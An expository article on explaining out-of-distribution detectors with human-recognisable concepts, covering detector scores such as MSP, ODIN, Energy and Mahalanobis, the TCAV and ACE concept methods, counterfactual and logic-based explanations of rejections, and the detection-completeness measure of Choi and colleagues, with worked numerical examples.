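# Concept-based explanations for out-of-distribution detectors

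## Out-of-distribution detectors and concept vectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs to a machine-learning classifier that come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). When an input is flagged, the system can withhold its answer, which is called rejection, and pass the case to a person. For example, a medical model with a detector can send an unusual scan to a doctor instead of naming a disease with unwarranted confidence.

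Most detectors reduce an input to a single number, which doesn't show why the input was flagged. Concept-based explanations try to give the reason in terms that people recognise, such as "furry dog skin" or "wavy sea surface". In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) proposed what was to their knowledge the first method for doing this. They combined earlier research on scoring how familiar an input is with earlier research on describing a neural network's internal state using human concepts. Most of the experiments use image classifiers.

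### A score and a threshold

A neural image classifier passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into positive values that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Users often read these values as probabilities, but they sum to one over the known classes only. A classifier with the classes "cat" and "dog" divides all its probability between those two when given a photograph of a teapot.

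The detector adds a score function S(x) and a threshold γ. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ γ and flags x as OOD otherwise, so higher scores mean more familiar inputs. Engineers often set γ using ID data alone, for instance at a value that 95% of ID inputs reach, in which case the detector wrongly flags about one ID input in twenty. Because of such errors, researchers use "detected-ID" and "detected-OOD" to describe the detector's decision, whether or not it is correct.

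Five scores recur in the research on explanations. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also showed that it is a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP still works as a detector because real digits tend to score even higher.

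ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, sharpens MSP with two changes. It divides every logit by a temperature T, and before scoring it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T)), with S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

The final score is S(x̃; T). The pixel shift tends to raise this score more for ID images than for OOD images. At a high temperature (Liang and colleagues went up to 1,000), the softmax values become almost equal, and the remaining differences in score depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit. They chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset in the test. Someone running a deployed system would not have these images, but Liang and colleagues report that the choice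 of tuning images seemed to matter little.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD images by changing the classifier itself. Their network computes each logit as a quotient, fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x), and the detector uses either maxᵢ hᵢ(x) or g(x) as its score. Here g is meant to approximate the probability that x is ID, and hᵢ the probability that x is ID and belongs to class i. Suppose that for some input the joint probability is 0.09 and the probability of being ID is 0.1. An ordinary classifier outputs only the ratio, 0.9, which suggests high confidence even though the input is probably not ID. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the quotient structure encourages h and g to take on these roles but doesn't guarantee it. The method also requires training the network with this structure from the start.

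The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, leaves the logits aside and measures distance among the activations. Let z be the activations of the second-to-last layer. From the training images Lee and colleagues compute the mean μₖ of z for every class k, and one covariance matrix V that all classes share. The score is minus the squared distance to the closest class:

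S(x) = maxₖ −(z − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

V⁻¹ gives more weight to departures along directions in which the training images barely vary. The full version adds a pixel shift like ODIN's and combines scores from several layers.

Finally, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the Energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. At temperature 1 it is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). (In the physicists' sign convention, the energy itself is the negative of this, so it is low for familiar inputs.) *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, describes the softmax as normalising away the absolute size of the logits, which Energy keeps. Log MSP equals the largest logit minus the Energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be high for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels useful evidence. In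 one of their examples, a classifier of small everyday photographs gave a familiar picture and a picture of a house number MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Three invented inputs to a three-class classifier show the arithmetic, with a threshold of 3 on the Energy score.

| Input | Logits | MSP | Energy score | Decision by Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.02 | accept |
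| B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.42 | 1.86 | flag |
| C | (2, −2, −3) | 0.98 | 2.02 | flag |

Subtracting 3 from each of A's logits gives C's, and this leaves the softmax values unchanged. MSP therefore gives A and C the same score, while Energy gives them different scores. But neither of B's scores, 0.42 and 1.86, shows what was unfamiliar about it. B might be an animal of an unknown species or a known species photographed through a dirty lens, and either could produce the same three logits.

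### How well detectors do, and on what

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three ID inputs score 5.0, 4.0 and 2.5 and two OOD inputs score 3.0 and 1.9, the ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Papers often report it as a percentage. The calculation uses no threshold, which makes the AUROC convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how well a detector performs at the single threshold a user has to choose.

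FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the best-known result of Liang and colleagues, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets. FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. On a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with Energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9. When the OOD data were photographs of textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell from 88.5 to 85.2.

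An OOD input may show a new kind of content, such as an animal that belongs to none of the training classes. This is called semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the content is familiar but looks different, because of blur or noise or because it is a drawing. Hsu and colleagues call this "non-semantic" shift and illustrate it with sketches and cartoons of objects that the classifier had learned from photographs. A detector's score alone does not distinguish the two kinds of shift, though they may call for different responses. A classifier has no correct label for a new kind of animal, but it may well label a slightly blurred dog correctly, in which case flagging the dog as OOD loses a correct answer.

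The five detectors date from 2016 to 2020, and some are still regularly used as baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with Energy, Mahalanobis and five others, including one based on the distance to an input's nearest neighbours in the training data. The new detector takes its features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few active features. Whether Energy or Mahalanobis performed better depended on the classifier. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, Energy had an average AUROC of 70.8 under semantic shift and Mahalanobis 89.4. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, Energy had 87.1 and Mahalanobis 74.0.

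That instability is general. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best on all of them. An explanation therefore has to concern a particular detector on a particular classifier, since what holds for Energy on ResNet-50 need not hold for Energy on a transformer. *BootOOD* (2025) also reports that scores on already trained classifiers often level off when the OOD inputs resemble the ID classes, which is where a person would most want to know why an input was flagged.

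Much current work uses large pretrained models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, applies simple scores such as Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours to the features of a general-purpose model, without class labels or further training. Other detectors use CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a shared space. According to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), this approach began in 2022 with MCM, which turns each ID class name into a short text and compares the image with all of them. Later versions add texts for unfamiliar content, such as "an unrelated object". Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, report that such detectors detect new kinds of content better than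 image-only ones and withstand image noise, but that rewording the texts can change the results markedly. In the tests of *SABRE* (2026), a system for choosing among detectors, Energy or MCM performed best on natural images, but on tissue images both kinds of score dropped to around chance or below and a density-based detector did best.

### Concepts as directions

Work on concepts began with classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes affect how a network classifies zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A few dozen can be enough; some of the experiments used 30 images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier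 on them to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector for "striped" is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary in activation space and points towards the striped side. The method does not change the network, and "striped" need not be one of the network's classes.

One use of the concept vector v is to measure how strongly a concept is present in an input. The concept score is the inner product ⟨a, v⟩, where a is the input's activations. For example, in a layer with two activations, a = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6) give a concept score of 3.0. Choi and colleagues use unit vectors so that the length of v doesn't affect the score. In a convolutional layer, each patch of the picture has its own activations, so they compute a score for each patch and keep the largest absolute value as the score for the whole picture. A patch of striped fur can therefore count wherever it appears, but a large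 negative product counts as much as a large positive one.

The other use is to measure whether a class depends on the concept. Let hₖ(a) be the logit of class k as a function of the layer's activations. TCAV asks how the logit changes when the activations move a tiny step ε along v, which is the directional derivative:

limit, as ε → 0, of [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε = ∇hₖ(a) · v

If the gradient in the two-number example is (0.5, −0.2), the derivative along the concept vector is 0.28, so a little more of the concept would raise the logit. An input can have a high concept score but a derivative near zero, which means the concept is present but the class logit barely responds to it. Kim and colleagues define the TCAV score as the fraction of a class's images with a positive derivative. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 90%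 of zebra pictures. The score ignores the size of each derivative, so it doesn't show that stripes account for 90% of the decision.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. This screens out meaningless vectors but can't show that a vector matches its label. The vector captures whatever sets the example pictures apart, which may include more than the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the example photographs contained suits.

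TCAV also requires someone to think of the concept beforehand. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement with ACE, an algorithm that finds concepts without labels. ACE starts with pictures of one class, 50 in the paper's experiments, and cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 pieces) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the normal input size and passes it through the network. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations and discards those far from the centre of their group. Asphalt, for example, forms its own group because it appears under nearly every police van. TCAV uses each remaining group as a set of example pictures and ranks the groups by their importance to the class.

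Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to pick the odd image out of six. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with concepts labelled by humans. When asked to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. People can therefore disagree about what the segments show even when they see that the segments belong together. ACE produces unnamed groups of image segments, and a person adds a description such as "furry dog skin" afterwards.

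Removing the five most important groups made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. An analyst using TCAV alone might never have thought to test for some of these groups. The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey.

Both methods assume that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in activation space, and that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. Kim and colleagues call this linear interpretability, and Choi and colleagues explicitly adopt it for detectors. ACE relies on it only partly, because it clusters by distance and uses directions only when TCAV fits a vector to each group. Kim and colleagues support the assumption with earlier findings that simple linear classifiers can recover meaningful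 properties from a network's activations. They acknowledge that translating activations into concepts this way may fail for some inputs and will never cover every human concept. Researchers have to measure the completeness of a given set of directions, which is how much of a detector's behaviour it preserves.

Even where the assumption holds, the directions need not be independent. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from orthogonal. If two unit vectors have an inner product of 0.6, moving one unit along the first adds 0.6 to the concept score of the second. The scores of two concepts can therefore rise or fall together on a flagged input even though only one concept has changed in the image.

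## Why a rejection is harder to explain than a classification

Researchers developed concept vectors to explain classifications, and Choi and colleagues doubt that a method that explains class predictions well will also explain detection. They consider the simplest approach, which is to use such a method unchanged to explain the classifier's output on some accepted inputs and some flagged ones, and then look for differences. A flag differs from a classification in several ways, each of which affects what an explanation has to contain.

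### What an explanation of a flag needs

When a classifier chooses "dolphin" over "seal", an analyst can explain the choice by pointing to something in the picture that raises one logit more than the other. A detector compares the input with everything familiar, so explaining its decision requires a reference for what is normal. A low score for "dolphin-like skin" means little unless the analyst knows how ordinary dolphin pictures score. Choi and colleagues use the average concept scores of correctly accepted inputs as this reference. The Mahalanobis detector already stores a mean for each class, so an analyst can see how far each activation lies from its usual value. MSP and Energy store no such means, so the analyst has to build the reference from other data.

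A detector may also flag an input because something is missing from it. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of empty sea "dolphin" and the detector flags it. The water is familiar from dolphin photographs, but there is no dolphin, and nobody can point to a region of the picture that shows this. Classifications can depend on absences too (a 1 is a 7 without the horizontal bar), but the difficulty arises more often with detectors, because an input that resembles none of the known classes lacks the typical features of all of them.

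A classifier names a class even for a picture that the detector flags. Choi and colleagues show pictures that a classifier labels "Dolphin", some of which the detector accepts and some of which it flags. Why the classifier chose "Dolphin" and why the detector flagged the picture are separate questions, though their answers can be connected. In another case, the classifier mistook a horse for a collie and the detector flagged the picture. Horses were among the classifier's 50 animal classes, so the flag was a detection error, although it stopped a wrong answer. An explanation that compares the picture with collies will correctly show that it doesn't look like one, but the fault is the classifier's. Choi and colleagues found that this kind of classifier error was the most common reason for detection errors.

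The paper raises a further difficulty in explaining why it includes no user study. A person judging the explanation of a class prediction can form a hypothesis first. For example, a dolphin picture should contain a fin and smooth grey skin, so if the explanation points to the water instead, the classifier may be unreliable. People have no comparable hypothesis about what makes an input unfamiliar. To judge an explanation of why the detector flagged an input, they would need a mental model of the whole range of normal inputs, and a few example pictures can hardly show whether that model is accurate.

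The argument is weaker when the explanation concerns a single predicted class, because most people know roughly what a dolphin picture should contain, even if they can't hold all 50 animals in mind at once. Having a hypothesis may also help less than the argument implies. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps of the pixels that mattered, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. One classifier had learned to rely on the background. For each of the three kinds of heat map, most participants said the map did not highlight the part they expected, so they had a hypothesis and saw it fail. Yet its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and some participants still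 recommended it. They turned down a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions. When a system rejects an input without giving a prediction, users lack the evidence these participants relied on most.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A system can reject an input because it is ambiguous, meaning too close to the boundary between known classes, or because it is novel, meaning very different from the training data. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) describe both reasons in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*. For a classifier of digits, a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8 is ambiguous, while a photograph of a shoe is novel. An explanation of the first rejection should name the competing digits and the strokes that make the scrawl hard to classify, whereas an explanation of the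 second should describe the features of the shoe that no digit has.

The same score can cover both. The classifiers that Artelt and colleagues study store a few labelled prototypes and give each input the class of the nearest one. Let d₊ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₋ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. One measure of certainty is the relative similarity:

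r(x) = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊)

This measure is 0 when the two distances are equal and approaches 0 when both are large. Another measure estimates the distance to the decision boundary as |d₊ − d₋| divided by twice the squared distance between the two prototypes. For example, a classifier of single numbers might have a prototype for one class at 0 and a prototype for the other at 4.

| Input | Relative similarity | Boundary distance | Situation |
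|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | typical |
| 2.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | ambiguous |
| 100 | 0.04 | 24.5 | novel |

A threshold of 0.1 on the relative similarity rejects both 2.04 and 100, but the score does not show that the reasons differ. Any threshold on the boundary distance that is low enough to accept the typical input also accepts 100.

Much of the research on explaining rejections concerns ambiguity. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha et al., 2024) defines a rejection as withholding a result that is "ambiguous enough", which for its classifiers means too close to the separating boundary. Such a classifier can accept an input that is extreme in every feature if it lies far enough from the boundary. The explanations therefore show why the classifier could not choose between two classes, and applying them to an OOD detector,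 which is meant to detect novel inputs, requires a further argument.

### Pixel attributions

An attribution method scores each pixel's relevance to the model's output and displays the scores as a heat map. The simplest version measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Attributions are the most popular kind of explanation for classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions help people notice that an input is OOD.

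Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps that two models give for the same image, where one model was trained on images of that kind and the image is OOD for the other. If the maps differ clearly, a person might learn to recognise the map of a model given an OOD image, but if they look alike, a person can learn little from the map about whether the image belongs to the model's domain. The comparison used a standard measure of visual similarity and the correlation between the two maps' rankings of pixels. The maps looked similar "in specific settings", and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that debugging by visual inspection alone might be misleading.

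This result doesn't show that attributions fail on every OOD input, and Choi and colleagues, who cite it, say only that attributions "may not" capture the difference. The result also concerns maps that explain the classifier's class prediction. An analyst could compute the same kind of map for the detector's score, which would explain the detector's decision but would still show only where the relevant pixels are.

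*Reimagining Anomalies*, by Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), gives an example of why location may not be enough to explain a rejection. The paper is about anomaly detection, where the model learns what counts as normal without having to name classes. In the example, an image is normal if it shows a red digit or a 1 in any colour, and the detector flags a green 7. A heat map highlights the 7's horizontal bar, which distinguishes it from a 1. But the 7 would also have been normal in red, and the highlighted bar doesn't show this. Every pixel of the digit has the same colour, and the relevant fact is that this colour isn't red.

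### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For a refused loan, it might say that the bank would have agreed if the applicant earned $500 more a month. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues applied the idea to rejections. If r is the certainty measure and θ the threshold below which the system rejects, they look for the input x′ that solves

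minimise ‖x − x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

The norm adds up the absolute changes over all features, which favours solutions that alter only a few of them.

Suppose a classifier has two features, a and b, each between 0 and 2, and computes the score s = 2a + b − 2. It predicts one class if s is at least 1, predicts the other if s is at most −1, and rejects the input if s is between −1 and 1. The input (1, 0.5) has a score of 0.5, so the classifier rejects it. Raising a by 0.25 brings the score to 1, so the classifier predicts the first class. Raising b by 0.5 has the same effect, while lowering a by 0.75 brings the score to −1, which gives the other class. The first change is the smallest, so it becomes the explanation.

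Now suppose that nearly all training inputs had b between 1.5 and 2. The input is then unusual because b = 0.5, but the counterfactual (1.25, 0.5) leaves b unchanged. It correctly shows how to get the input accepted, since this classifier rejects for ambiguity and changing a is the smallest change that takes the input out of the ambiguous band, but it doesn't show what was unusual. Counterfactuals are also rarely unique, as Artelt and colleagues acknowledge, and choosing the smallest determines which one to show without making the others less valid.

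*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, by Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), measures how large this gap can be. Their method treats the reject option as a black box. It generates variations of a rejected input, records which ones the system also rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is either the features that matter most in the tree or a counterfactual computed from it. To create rejections with a known cause, they added random noise to 30% of the features in four medical and chemical datasets and kept only the inputs that the system rejected because of the noise. They then counted how many of the noisy features each explanation contained.

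Across the four datasets and three kinds of classifier, counterfactuals recovered between 4% and 50% of the noisy features on average, and feature importances between 18% and 58%. Feature importances recovered more in all twelve combinations. Artelt and colleagues attribute the low figures to their preference for short explanations, which are bound to miss some features, and to the decision trees, which seemed insensitive to the noise.

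The low figures may also be due to the design of the reject option. It compares the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes with the gaps seen on held-out data, so it reacts to ambiguity even when noise is the cause. A noisy feature that did not narrow the gap played no part in the rejection, so a faithful explanation may leave it out. The low figures therefore don't prove that the explanations were wrong about the system, but they do show that someone trying to find out which measurements had gone wrong would often have failed.

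Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, made counterfactuals part of the detector. Let z again be the activations of the second-to-last layer, and ŷ the predicted class. For every other class y, their method finds a counterfactual c_y, a nearby point that the network assigns to y. The score is the average distance to these points, divided by the distance from z to the training mean μ:

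S(x) = average over y ≠ ŷ of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

The detector is based on the idea that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes than in-distribution (ID) inputs do. In the simpler of its two search methods, the counterfactual is the nearest training example that the network puts in the other class. The detector was compared with eight existing ones, including MSP, ODIN and Energy, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (its 100-class counterpart) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class set of photographs), with results averaged over four OOD datasets in each case.

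| ID dataset | AUROC, counterfactual distance | AUROC, best of the eight | FPR95, counterfactual distance | FPR95, best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 13.8% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 33.6% | 35.0% |

Stoica and colleagues suggest that the lead on CIFAR-100 is large because measuring the distance to more boundaries makes the score more accurate, but the lead is small on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results also come from different search methods, whichever did better on each dataset.

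To explain its output, the detector shows the training images closest to the input, from the predicted class and from the other classes. In a demonstration, Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The closest 3s looked unlike the 8, and some 2s were closer to it than the 3s were. The researchers argue that a user who sees that none of the retrieved digits match will recognise the input as a new kind of digit. They also argue that the same display can help users distinguish new kinds of input from confusing cases near the boundary between known classes.

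The score can't distinguish ambiguity from novelty, because it is low both when the boundaries are near and when z is far from the training mean. The relative similarity has much the same problem. The counterfactuals also lead to another known class, whereas a person who asks about a flag wants to know what would have to change for the input to be accepted. The person looking at the digits has to judge that the 8 is new, and can do so because they know what an 8 is. That judgement would be much harder with an unfamiliar tissue scan, and Stoica and colleagues have not yet tested the display on users.

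Liznerski and colleagues do look for changes that would make the detector accept an input. For the green 7, their method produces several images that the detector classifies as normal, including a green 1, made by erasing the bar, and a red 7. Either change is enough on its own, so the two images together show that the 7 was anomalous because it had neither the right shape nor the right colour. A single counterfactual would have shown only the shape or only the colour.

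A generator network makes these images from the original image, a target anomaly score and a number k that selects the kind of change. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. A third learns to predict k from the images before and after the change, so that different values of k come to produce visibly different changes. To keep the changes small, the generator must also learn to return an image unaltered if it already has the target score, and to undo its own changes.

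This comes close to an explanation by concepts, though the changes are numbered rather than named, so a person has to interpret them. The method is also demanding, since Liznerski and colleagues trained a new generator for each definition of normal. They used example outliers, such as handwritten letters for a detector of digits, to train the generator and two of their three detectors. The approach suits inputs that are close to normal. A green 7 is one stroke away from a green 1, but no small change would turn a teapot into a dog, and a generator that replaced the whole picture would explain very little.

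### Smallest sufficient sets of features

Logic-based methods offer a guarantee that heat maps and counterfactuals lack. An abductive explanation is a set of features, none of them superfluous, whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Rocha Filho and colleagues use a small example to show why one can't read such an explanation off a linear classifier's weights. Their classifier has the score −0.8f₁ + 2f₂ + 0.05, with both features between 0 and 1, and predicts the positive class when the score is above 0. For the input (0.0526, 0.3), f₁ alone guarantees the positive class despite its smaller weight, since the score stays just above 0 even if f₂ falls to 0. Fixing only f₂ is not enough, because f₁ = 1 would reverse the decision.

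Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, compute the smallest such sets for linear models that reject any input whose score falls between two thresholds. They fix the features in a candidate set and find the highest and lowest scores the other features could produce. The set explains a rejection only if both scores lie between the thresholds. In the earlier example with s = 2a + b − 2, fixing a = 1 leaves s = b, which can rise to 2, where the input is no longer rejected. Fixing b = 0.5 lets s range from −1.5 to 2.5. The smallest explanation for the rejection of (1, 0.5) therefore contains both features. For the accepted input (2, 1), fixing a = 2 keeps s at 2 or more, so that feature alone explains the acceptance.

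In their experiments, explanations were also longer for rejected inputs on seven of ten datasets. For forest cover types, explanations of rejected inputs averaged 44 of 54 features, against 20 for classified inputs. For handwritten 3s and 8s, they averaged 533 of 784 pixels, against 253, although only three of the 41 digits were rejected. Fernandes and Rocha attribute the difference to the two thresholds, because a rejected input has to stay clear of both and a classified input only has to stay on one side of one.

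That reason applies to ambiguity but does not necessarily apply to novelty. Suppose a detector flags any input with (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² > 4, where the features a and b can take any value. If a = 4, the detector flags the input whatever b is, so a alone explains the flag. Guaranteeing acceptance requires fixing both features, so a flag for novelty can have a shorter sufficient explanation than an acceptance. For the detectors in the previous section, however, the features would have to be pixels or activations, and finding exact explanations of this kind is generally impractical for deep networks.

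Short explanations are possible without the guarantee. Anchors, which searches for sufficient features by sampling, needed about two features to explain rejected inputs in a spam email dataset, while the exact method needed 44. On the rejected digits, Anchors averaged zero features because it returned an empty rule.

Even an exact explanation can be hard to use. Fernandes and Rocha show a rejected digit whose smallest sufficient set has 417 pixels, more than half of the image, and note that some of these pixels may lie outside the pen stroke. For medical records, a set of features might be a list of blood values that a doctor can check, but for an image, someone still has to work out what the pixels have in common.

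## Testing whether concepts can reproduce the detector

A concept such as "furry dog skin" describes what a group of pixels has in common, so the user does not have to work it out. But an explanation can use easily understood concepts and still leave out most of what determines the detector's score. Choi and colleagues therefore test whether a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce the detector's behaviour, extending an earlier test for classifiers.

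### Rebuilding a classifier from concept scores

TCAV and ACE rank concepts by their importance to a class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts can all rank highly and still be far from enough to explain the predictions. Their example is a model that outputs the exclusive-or of m yes/no concepts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than a coin toss. TCAV may also miss such concepts, because it measures the effect of a small step along one direction, and each of these concepts matters only in combination with the rest.

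Yeh and colleagues test a set of concepts by keeping only a layer's concept scores and checking how well the classifier still works. Let a be the layer's activations and h the part of the network after it. In the fifth convolutional layer of the image network VGG-16, a contains 512 numbers for each of 49 overlapping image patches. With m concept vectors, each patch has only m concept scores. Yeh and colleagues set scores below a threshold to zero, because they take a low score to mean only that the patch is not close to the concept, and then rescale each patch's scores to unit length. A small network g rebuilds the full activations from the concept scores v, and h makes a prediction from the rebuilt activations g(v).

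Keeping h, instead of training a new classifier directly on the concept scores, ties the result to the model being explained. It also saves computation because only g needs training. In the experiments, g has two layers, with 500 hidden units.

Classification completeness is the share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy that survives:

classification completeness = [max over g of P(y = argmaxₖ hₖ(g(v))) − r] / [P(y = argmaxₖ hₖ(a)) − r]

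Here y is the correct label and r is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 1 means the rebuilt classifier is as accurate as the original, and 0 means it is no better than chance. In the exclusive-or example, all m concepts together have a completeness of 1, and any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0.

Yeh and colleagues also use this idea to find concepts. They adjust the concept vectors and g together so that the rebuilt classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. They add a term that keeps each vector close to a group of image patches and away from the other vectors, which is meant to make the concepts easier to recognise. They train on the classifier's own data, without any OOD inputs.

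### Running the detector twice

Choi and colleagues run the same detector on the original activations and on the rebuilt ones. The score function, the threshold and h stay the same, so any difference in the scores comes from the rebuilding. If the concepts contain everything the detector needs, and g recovers it from them, each input receives nearly the same score both times. The comparison does not depend on how the detector computes its score, so the same test works for MSP, Energy and Mahalanobis.

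Detection completeness replaces accuracy with AUROC:

detection completeness = (best rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

The rebuilt detector's AUROC is again the maximum over all possible g. If the original detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt one has 0.81, the detection completeness is (0.81 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.775. A plain ratio of the two AUROCs would be 0.90, and it would still be 0.56 if the rebuilt detector performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

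Completeness can exceed 1, since the rebuilt detector may do better than the original on some datasets. It is also unstable when the original detector is close to chance. For example, if the original has an AUROC of 0.52 and the rebuilt detector has 0.54, completeness is 2, although neither detector is of much use.

Because an explanation usually concerns inputs with the same predicted class, Choi and colleagues also define a per-class version. For the class "Collie", it uses the rebuilt detector's AUROC on only the ID and OOD inputs that the rebuilt classifier labels "Collie". The denominator is still the original detector's AUROC on all inputs, minus 0.5.

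A global denominator puts all classes on the same scale and doesn't change with the set of concepts under test. It is also more stable than a per-class denominator. The test set used by Choi and colleagues has 3,772 ID images in 50 classes, or about 75 per class, and the original AUROC for a single class could easily be near 0.5. Dividing by its small margin over 0.5 would greatly enlarge chance differences.

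However, the per-class value no longer measures the share of the detector's performance that the reconstruction preserves. Suppose the original AUROC is 0.90 overall but only 0.70 among images labelled "Collie". A perfect reconstruction would then have a per-class completeness of 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, even though no performance was lost. Choi and colleagues use the per-class version to rank concepts within one class, where this matters less because all the concepts share the same denominator.

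### Concepts learned for the classifier alone

Choi and colleagues compared concepts learned for both the classifier and the detector with concepts learned by the method of Yeh and colleagues, which considers only the classifier. The classifier was an Inception-V3 network trained on 50 kinds of animal, the detector was MSP, and the OOD test data came from SUN, a collection of scene photographs.

| Concepts learned for | Classification completeness | Detection completeness |
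|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.977 | 0.782 |
| Classifier and detector | 0.984 | 0.961 |

The original classifier was right on 92.1% of the test images, so a classification completeness of 0.977 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. By this measure, the first set of concepts explains the classifier almost fully, but the detector rebuilt with it lost about 22% of its above-chance AUROC, compared with 4% for the second set. Concepts learned for the classifier alone also had the lowest detection completeness for the other four detectors in the study.

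The 95% confidence intervals for these values are about ±0.001 or narrower, so the choice of test images can't explain the gap. But the intervals come from resampling the test set, so they don't show how much the values would vary if the concepts were learned again. Besides having a different purpose, the second method used OOD images during learning and tends to produce more distinct concepts. In one comparison for the Energy detector, both methods started with 100 vectors, and removing near-duplicates left 44 from the classifier-only method and all 100 from the other. Choi and colleagues say the detector takes more concepts to explain because it depends on finer details.

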